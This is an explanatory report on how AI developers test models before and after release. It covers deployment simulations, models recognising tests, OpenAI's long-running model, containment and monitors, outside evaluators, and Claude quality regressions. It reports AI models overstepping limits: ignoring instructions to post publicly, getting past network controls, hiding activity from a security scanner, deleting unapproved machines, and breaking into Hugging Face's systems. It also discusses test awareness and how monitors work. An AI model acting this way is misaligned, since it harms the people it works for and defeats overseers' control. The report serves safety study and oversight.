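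These risks need targeted tests, in which specialists deliberately create the dangerous situation. Targeted tests are also needed because attackers choose their words to defeat the model and change tactics when they fail, so ordinary past conversations are a poor guide to what they will try. Past conversations are also a poor guide to how people will use new abilities. If the old model could not carry out a cyberattack, its users had little reason to ask for one in the way they might ask its successor. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its simulation alongside separate biological and cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time used to search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that unlock many kinds of forbidden answers.

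Researchers are also trying to estimate rare risks from fewer samples. One approach is to test a larger share of risky conversations, then weight the results by how common those conversations are. If 1% of all conversations concern dangerous chemicals, and a tester finds 20 failures in 100,000 of them, those conversations contribute 0.2 failures per 100,000 conversations overall. Finding 20 such failures in a random sample would take about 10 million conversations. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea, importance sampling, to the model's possible answers. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri instead use a version of the model with less safety training, which fails much more often, to estimate how often the safer version will fail. They tested this on a small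 model, Qwen 3 4B.

### Why realistic messages make a test harder to recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. If it does, a good result is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

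Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Its written reasoning suggested that it recognized the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py".

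Replayed conversations mostly lack these features because real people wrote the messages for their own purposes. The messages contain typing errors, changes of subject and half-explained problems, which a test writer would struggle to invent in such variety. Some real conversations still look like tests, and most of the detector's false alarms involved schoolwork or users casually trying out the model.

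The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for metagaming, which means thinking about how somebody will grade or monitor the work. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones and 76% of tests designed to tempt the model into cheating. The rate may have been slightly lower in simulation because the model had fewer reasons to be suspicious. A reply to the LessWrong version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happened less often in the basic simulation.

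These measurements can miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. The results are still reassuring, because the detector's verdicts and the model's reasoning differed little between real and simulated conversations.

### Coding agents and later releases

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act through tools. An agent may call hundreds of them to read files, run programs or contact other services. Giving an untested model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second AI model to imitate the tools. This second model has access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only connections to outside services.

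Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They asked another model, the judge, to tell a real continuation from a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time with a basic tool simulator and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all the extra information. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds. In later system cards, the judge picked the simulated version about 42% of the time, so the imitation was still good but easier to spot.

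OpenAI used both kinds of simulation before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. For ChatGPT, it compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates. If the simulation halves every rate, the ratio between the two models is still correct. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. It judged the rise acceptable because the rate remained low, but published no threshold above which it would have blocked the release.

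The simulation of staff coding work gave a clearer sign that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring during internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user had allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and may have destroyed unsaved changes.

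OpenAI has found it difficult to keep checking its forecasts. It had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it changed the simulation so much afterwards that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. It promised to make such checks a priority in future. A developer that keeps improving its simulation could avoid this problem by saving the old version and running it again after release. In September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra included a simulation of internal coding work but no forecast for ChatGPT.

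That simulation covered 54,218 coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so suspicion stated in the reasoning does not explain the improvement. OpenAI could not remove tasks in which a model suspected a test but left this out of its written reasoning. Apollo Research ran separate tests of Astra and, according to the newsletter Transformer, concluded that the model's awareness of being tested was high enough that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

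## OpenAI's long-running model: checks before staff use

A simulation based on past conversations is a poor guide to how a model will behave on tasks much longer than earlier models could attempt. OpenAI faced this problem in 2026 with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, the same model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model acted outside its limits in ways that the existing evaluations had not caught. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

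### What the existing tests missed

The new model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI gave it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as they can. OpenAI told the model to post its results only in the company's Slack. Under the benchmark's own instructions, entrants post their results publicly on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed those instructions instead and got past the controls meant to keep it off the outside network. On another task, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and it disguised part of its activity from a security scanner.

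Persistence can turn a small weakness into a likely failure. Suppose each attempt to get past a restriction has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. A model that gives up after five attempts gets past it about 5% of the time, while a model that makes 200 attempts gets past it about 87% of the time. A short test that allows only five attempts would not reveal this difference.

Long tasks also weaken controls that judge one action at a time. An assistant may have permission to read a customer list, compress files and send email, but emailing the compressed customer list to a stranger would be a serious breach. OpenAI concluded that it had to monitor the whole sequence of actions in a task, called the trajectory, and consider its likely outcome.

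OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but several entrants had already seen the new training method and used it, and a series of later records cited it. The spread of a useful method did little harm. But if the model had posted confidential data, OpenAI could not have taken it back, even though no member of the public had used the model.

### How OpenAI restored access

OpenAI turned the incidents into evaluations. It wanted tests that matched real staff use in content and length, and it found that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on. After training to correct this, the model stayed within its limits for longer.

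A new monitor reads the whole task history as it grows. If the model seems to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the record and decides whether to continue. User review works well for false alarms, but it leaves the decision to the person who wants the task finished. A busy user who has dismissed ten false alarms may dismiss a real one. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

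To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The replay is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed or what share the monitor caught, and it is the only source for this account. Even if the monitor had no serious misses in 30 cases, its true rate of serious misses could be almost 10%. OpenAI already knew these cases and had probably designed the safeguards with them in mind, so success on them doesn't show that the monitor would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. A model may also behave better the second time by chance.

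Some of the misses also look worse than "low severity" suggests. In one, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments, and failed. In another, it ran a command to end every process it had permission to end in its environment, but the command timed out. Neither did much damage, partly by luck. A test of safeguards should also consider the damage an action could have done.

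Still, the limited rollout let OpenAI find these faults while few people were using the model and access was easy to withdraw. OpenAI takes this as support for its practice of releasing models in stages.

### Why a check at public release comes too late

A release check protects the public from a model the developer is about to ship. It does nothing about harm the model causes earlier, during training, testing or staff use. If the developer never plans to ship the model, the check may not happen.

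A model of this kind caused a much more serious incident in July 2026, which OpenAI later called a "warning shot". 日本時事新聞 reports that during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

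Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught this. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, also warns that a misaligned model could run without authorisation inside the company or corrupt the training of its successor. The danger depends on both the model and the company's procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alert. Apollo is an outside evaluator, so it has an interest in arguing for earlier access. But *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also warns that risks now emerge during development.

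OpenAI's earlier rules focused on release. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needed sufficient safeguards before deployment. Only a model at the more dangerous "Critical" level also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to deploy it. Legal duties can also extend to internal use, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers in some cases.

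An alignment test before staff use would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, because the models escaped during an evaluation. A developer therefore has to contain a powerful model securely before testing how dangerous it is. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before OpenAI's models went rogue. The executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

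### Safety documentation before training continues

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for safety documentation that would ideally amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a training run is acceptably safe. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

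According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary of the guidelines, the documentation has to cover three subjects:

- **Alignment training:** how the team finds and repairs faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment:** how several layers of security hold the model, and how red teams keep looking for weaknesses in them.
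- **Monitoring:** how reliably monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and how soon somebody must respond to a priority alert. If nobody responds in time, the run pauses automatically.

Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes up both in a dissent report. The training team must respond to it. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the documentation, and each reviewer can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and performance reviews take this into account.

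A safety case may also stop holding during a run, for example if somebody discovers a new security flaw that undermines the evidence for containment. OpenAI therefore wants a plan for immediately pausing every affected run. It also wants tamper-proof records of what the models did, so that investigators can find out what went wrong. After a serious incident, investigators would look for the cause by rerunning parts of the training with one element changed or removed, and the company would publish the conclusions. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update did not include this kind of experiment.

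The veto is a large change from the GPT-4o decision, in which good results outweighed the testers' doubts. A single senior reviewer who remains unconvinced can now stop the work. But the reviewers are all company leaders and share the company's interest in finishing the run. The two employees who warned about security would have had no veto, although a dissent report might have forced somebody to answer them. The automatic pause depends less on anyone's courage, because work stops unless someone responds. In late September, OpenAI was still implementing these measures.

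### Reviews before staff use and before release

日本時事新聞 reports that the main safeguards change as a model passes the safety reviews OpenAI set out in November. During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if Control Room fails.

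A 35-second switch helps only once somebody decides to use it, so its speed may matter less than who has to make that decision. When a model in training questioned an outside chatbot in September, the work continued for two and a half hours after a person had started to investigate. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet. After the incident, the company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

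Before staff use, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and its monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Once staff start using the model, containment matters less because they need it to work with real systems. OpenAI instead applies the public product's filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons. It generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on a reviewer that sends risky actions back to them for a decision. Its monitors look particularly for attempts to send confidential data to unauthorised destinations.

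Staff use then shows OpenAI how the model behaves in real work, which is evidence for the release decision. If the evidence falls short of OpenAI's standard, the company may stop training or hold back the release. The internal group that advises on severe risks can also examine the decision at each stage.

This sequence fits the long-running model well. The model's faults appeared in limited use, so reviewers could consider them before access was widened. However, the staff who use a model first bear some of the risk, and so do outsiders such as Hugging Face if containment fails. Limited use is therefore a reasonable way to find faults only if the developer has already ruled out the most serious ones.

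### Anthropic and the force of a failed check

A check is effective only if someone has to act on a bad result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies commonly set out when to test, for example during training, before deployment and afterwards. They also commonly include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before suitable safeguards are ready.

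Anthropic weakened the second of these in February 2026, when it removed its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Those commitments applied even if competitors carried on. Anthropic can still delay a model, restrict its use or add safeguards after a failed check, but it is no longer committed in advance to stopping. Its leadership has to decide whether to stop when it already knows how much the company would lose from a delay.

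A serious argument for this flexibility is that a pause by one careful developer may do little to reduce the overall danger if less careful ones continue. But the change also removes much of the advantage of fixing a threshold before the results arrive. OpenAI's veto has a related limit, since it allows a reviewer to stop a run but doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

Public scrutiny can make a bad result harder to ignore. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the concern that followed a recent outside report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its development of new models. Some people called for regulation in response. An evaluation before public release would probably not have covered this speedup, because it comes from how a company uses its models internally.

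### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes giving outside evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. It recommends continuously assessing alignment, monitoring and security controls, publishing detailed reports at least every quarter, and having a clear way to escalate disputes.

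Anthropic pledged that month to host outside evaluators with employee-level access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made the same promise on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the organisations' terms differ considerably.

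| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests missed | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, should follow |
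| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment should follow in early 2027 |

Three of these pilots directly address weaknesses seen in the long-running model case. METR can search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, Transluce can judge the tests themselves, and Apollo can look for misbehaviour during staff use. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's work may still make models safer, but it provides less independent scrutiny than the other three pilots.

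Transluce's assessors have much more access than ordinary outside testers. They can use at least one internal-only model and see the models' unedited written reasoning, selected private evaluations, many records from past training and the safety case documentation. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends.

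Transluce itself writes that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

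The publication rules also limit what the public can learn. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The long-running model was internal when it misbehaved, as was the main model in the Hugging Face incident, so if Transluce found a similar fault, the public might never hear of it. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report and could act on it.

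Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers would then at least know that something was missing. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, a principle described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use, but harder to justify for a finding that a safety test was poor.

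If Transluce and its contact at OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly if the normal route fails. None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a training run or a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions about development. A report that arrives after four months is a poor substitute for the continuous assessment that GovAI recommends, since OpenAI may have replaced the model by then.

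### The October dismissals

OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators were in dispute before the pilot began. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak replied that the company had faulted how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job.

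Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend themselves more fully in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They write that they acted within the mandates of their jobs and that the company was still developing its rules during the investigation. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders. Wang, who had co-led the safety case programme, says she accidentally opened a sensitive email through access she had already asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes.

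OpenAI has not said publicly which actions broke which policies, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The letter asks the company to keep its promise of employee-like access for evaluators and to set out clearly how staff may work with them. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. Evaluators rely on employees to point out what they have missed, and employees will be reluctant to do so if they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

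## Claude's drops in quality: faults introduced after release

OpenAI's safety reviews examine a model before more people can use it. But the model's answers can get worse later without any retraining, because its developer keeps changing the servers, settings and instructions around it. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such episodes. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) covers faults in the servers that run Claude. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) covers changes to Claude Code, the company's programming assistant.

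| Fault | Live | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour; about 30% of Claude Code users at least once |
| Replies contained stray characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | No count published; Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Software lost the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August to 12 September 2025 | No count published; Haiku 3.5, and probably some use of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
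| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | No count published; most users kept the new default |
| Claude Code kept deleting its reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | No count published; sessions resumed after more than an hour |
| A new instruction cut replies short | 16 to 20 April 2026 | No count published; Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

### The server faults of August 2025

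The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The fault affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic sent many more to those servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google were much less affected, with peaks of 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and under 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the correction had not fully reached Amazon's service when the postmortem came out.

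The stray characters came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An English answer could contain a Thai word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a notice in which Anthropic said that a software rollout had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, until 28 August, and that it had undone the rollout for that model. The dates suggest that this was the same fault. If so, Sonnet 4 users had it for five days after Anthropic removed it from Opus.

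Claude chooses each token at random from the most likely candidates. In December 2024, engineers found that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when they had turned the randomness off, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug, in which a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the bug could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

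Users noticed the faults first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change. On 9 September, Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults as resolved. Three days later, after users had reported problems that fitted one of these faults, Anthropic added that it had also affected Opus 3.

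Anthropic normally checks server changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tries them on a small "canary" group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and can still reach the right answer. The company also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

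Anthropic then added a test for unexpected characters before each deployment and built evaluations that separate working software from broken software more reliably. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems, where they could catch a routing fault, and to build debugging tools that protect users' privacy.

### The Claude Code changes of spring 2026

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort was much faster but gave slightly worse results, and the company misjudged how much users would mind the loss. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and later made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. It reversed the decision after users said they would rather have better answers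 by default.

An ordinary programming error deleted Claude's reasoning. Claude Code keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, which would make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Each deletion also made the servers reprocess more text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

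This error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One experiment changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. On the forum Hacker News, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, had told users that a setting that hid the reasoning changed only the display. That may not have been the same change, but a change to the display alone can evidently hide a fault from the people looking for it. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

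Afterwards, Anthropic gave its automated reviewer the faulty code, along with related code for context. The reviewer found the error when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. The company is now giving the reviewer more of this context, though finding one known bug doesn't show how many others it would find or how often it would object to good code. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have, since many had been using one meant for testing new features.

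Anthropic introduced the length limits with Opus 4.7, which tends to write more than its predecessor. The model was told to use at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so they withdrew the instruction. Anthropic now promises to run broad evaluations for each model after every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises a gradual rollout for any change that might lower quality, with a "soak period" in which the change runs for a while before the rollout continues.

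Gradual rollouts help only if somebody can measure the damage in the small group that gets the change first. Anthropic already used such groups, called canary groups, in 2025, and they did not reveal the server faults.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes customers who cancelled their subscriptions and felt that the company had at first blamed them. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, counting defects, security problems and task completion. Anthropic's 3% figure comes from one evaluation of one change, so it doesn't contradict the 47%. Nolan also cites tests by the company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These figures compare different models and are almost equal, so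 they are poor evidence of a decline during March and April.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, but it attributed the Claude Code problems to specific technical causes and has said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That denial is true only if "models" excludes product settings, because Anthropic knew that the lower default setting slightly reduced quality when it chose it.

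### What a release check could have caught

These faults came from changes to servers, settings and prompts, not from a newly trained model. In April, businesses that called Opus 4.6 through the API got normal service, while Claude Code users got worse answers from the same model. Even a perfect evaluation of the model would have found nothing wrong. A release check therefore doesn't protect users from later changes of this kind.

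Rerunning the same tests every night would not necessarily have solved the problem. Anthropic tested most of these changes before they went live. The tests of the effort change worked, and the company accepted the result. The tests of the prompt change were too narrow. Its length limits shipped on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a release check on the whole product could have covered them. Catching the deleted reasoning would have required a test that left a session idle for over an hour, or moved the clock forward, and then asked for several more edits that depended on earlier decisions. Each change needs its own small release check, designed around what that change might break.

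Some of these checks can be exact, use few resources and need no benchmark score. For example, a program can count the short requests that reach servers meant for long ones, or look for Thai characters in an answer to an English question. Statistical tests can also find faults that nobody imagined, but they need many more resources to run well.

### False alarms from nightly tests

Suppose a company runs 40 independent tests every night, and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. It will get an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms a night, and somebody has to investigate each one. The chance of at least one false alarm on a given night is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. If the tests are related, for example because they share questions, the average is still two, but the false alarms tend to occur together on fewer nights.

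A stricter threshold that lets each test raise a false alarm only 0.125% of the time cuts the chance of any false alarm in a night to about 5%. But each test then needs roughly twice as many cases to find the same real fault equally often.

Another option is to repeat a failed test on fresh cases before telling anyone. Two failures in a row happen by chance only 0.25% of the time, so the company gets one false alarm about every ten nights. But if each run has an 80% chance of detecting a real fault, both runs detect it only 64% of the time. The fault will still be there the next night, though, and the chance of missing it three nights in a row is about 5%. A delay of a few nights is acceptable for a small loss of coding quality, but not for a fault that could expose customers' data.

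### How many cases a test needs

Small drops in quality need large tests. Suppose the old version succeeds on 90% of tasks and the new one on 88%. If the company tests each version on a separate random sample, the number of cases per version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800.

Here 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a two-point fall. Detecting a one-point fall would require about four times as many cases. Forty tests for a two-point fall would take 304,000 tasks across both versions. If a task costs 10 cents, that is about $30,000 a night.

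Comparing both versions on the same cases can require far fewer cases than testing them on separate samples. Separate samples may give one version a lower score because it got harder questions, and using the same questions removes this source of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired comparison whenever practicable, because even unrelated models tend to find the same questions hard. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that only the cases on which the versions disagree help to show which is better.

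Suppose the new version fails 4% of the cases that the old one got right, and gets right another 2% that the old one failed, both as shares of the whole test. The fall is still two points, but the versions disagree on only 6% of cases. The company now needs about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.06 / 0.02² ≈ 1,200.

In a test of that size, 48 cases would get worse and 24 would get better. If the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared only the scores of 90% and 88% would expect a gap this large by chance about 12% of the time, and might dismiss it. Pairing helps less when the versions disagree more often. If their mistakes were completely unrelated, they would disagree on almost 20% of cases, and pairing would not help at all.

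Comparing the new version with the old one can still miss a server fault. If both versions run tonight on the same broken servers, both may get worse while the gap between them stays the same. To find such a fault, the company has to compare tonight's answers with stored results for the same cases from a time when the service worked.

Some changes in a model's answers are harmless. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 25,000 questions. Repeating the test, or moving it to other hardware or software, changed the score on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions without making the model significantly worse. An alert triggered by any changed answer would therefore go off every night. On a larger Llama model and about 20,000 questions, they detected a real drop of only 0.3 points after compressing some of the model's working memory. The evidence was modest, with a p-value of 0.025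 across all questions. A company running 40 tests a night would expect, on average, one result that extreme each night even if nothing had changed.

Tests can also drop questions whose results rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran the original small model ten times with some added randomness and found that almost half the questions in a 12,000-question benchmark never changed between right and wrong. Removing them kept 86% to 89% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. However, the shorter test no longer gives a meaningful overall score, and a new kind of bug might affect the model's answers to the very questions that were removed.

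Asking each question several times also reduces noise. In Miller's worked example, a test of 198 questions can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) supports this approach, as it found that a model's own variation typically causes more noise than the choice of questions. But new questions help more if the company can write them. On Miller's assumptions, 1,980 different questions would need the same number of answers as 198 questions asked ten times, and could detect a difference of about 4.2 points. The questions have to be really different, because 40 wordings of one refund request give a company much less information than 40 separate problems. When Miller allowed for related questions in a reading test with many questions per passage, the uncertainty tripled.

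A fault that affects few people is hard to detect in an average. Suppose requests sent to the wrong servers succeed 60% of the time instead of 90%. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall success rate falls by only 0.24 points, and a test with separate samples would need about 250,000 cases per version to detect it. If it affects 16% of requests, the rate falls by 4.8 points, and about 740 cases per version are enough. If the company tested those servers separately, it would need only about 30 cases per version. It should therefore report results by server type, product and customer group as well as overall, though each extra breakdown adds another chance of a false alarm.

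Reusing the same cases every night also lets engineers gradually tune the product to them, so a good score becomes less informative over time.

### Who answers an alarm

Anthropic's reports don't name the person or team that could order a rollback. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, requires every monitored signal to have an owner, a threshold that triggers review, and evidence that staff would detect a problem before it did harm. If there are more alarms than reviewers can handle, someone more senior has to decide what to do, because the proposal doesn't count a signal as monitored unless someone reviews it.

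For a service like Claude, the owner should be an engineer on duty for the part that changed. That engineer needs a list of all recent changes, including routine ones, because Anthropic did not immediately connect the complaints of 29 August with the traffic change. The engineer should also be allowed to restore the previous prompt, default setting, routing rule or software version without holding a meeting or first proving the cause. Anthropic rolled back the faulty word-selection software for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug on that model.

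The product manager, not the engineer, should decide whether faster answers are worth a small loss of quality. The managers responsible for the service and its safety must approve withdrawing a whole model or restoring software that lacks a security fix. A rollback can expose old bugs, as removing the December workaround did, so the engineer should rerun the relevant tests afterwards.

Staff will sometimes decide to ignore an alarm. In Srivastava's scheme, any exception to the rules for authorising a system needs a written reason, a named approver and an end date. A company could require the same for muted alarms, so that an alarm muted during a busy week is not still muted a year later.

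### What to rerun after a change

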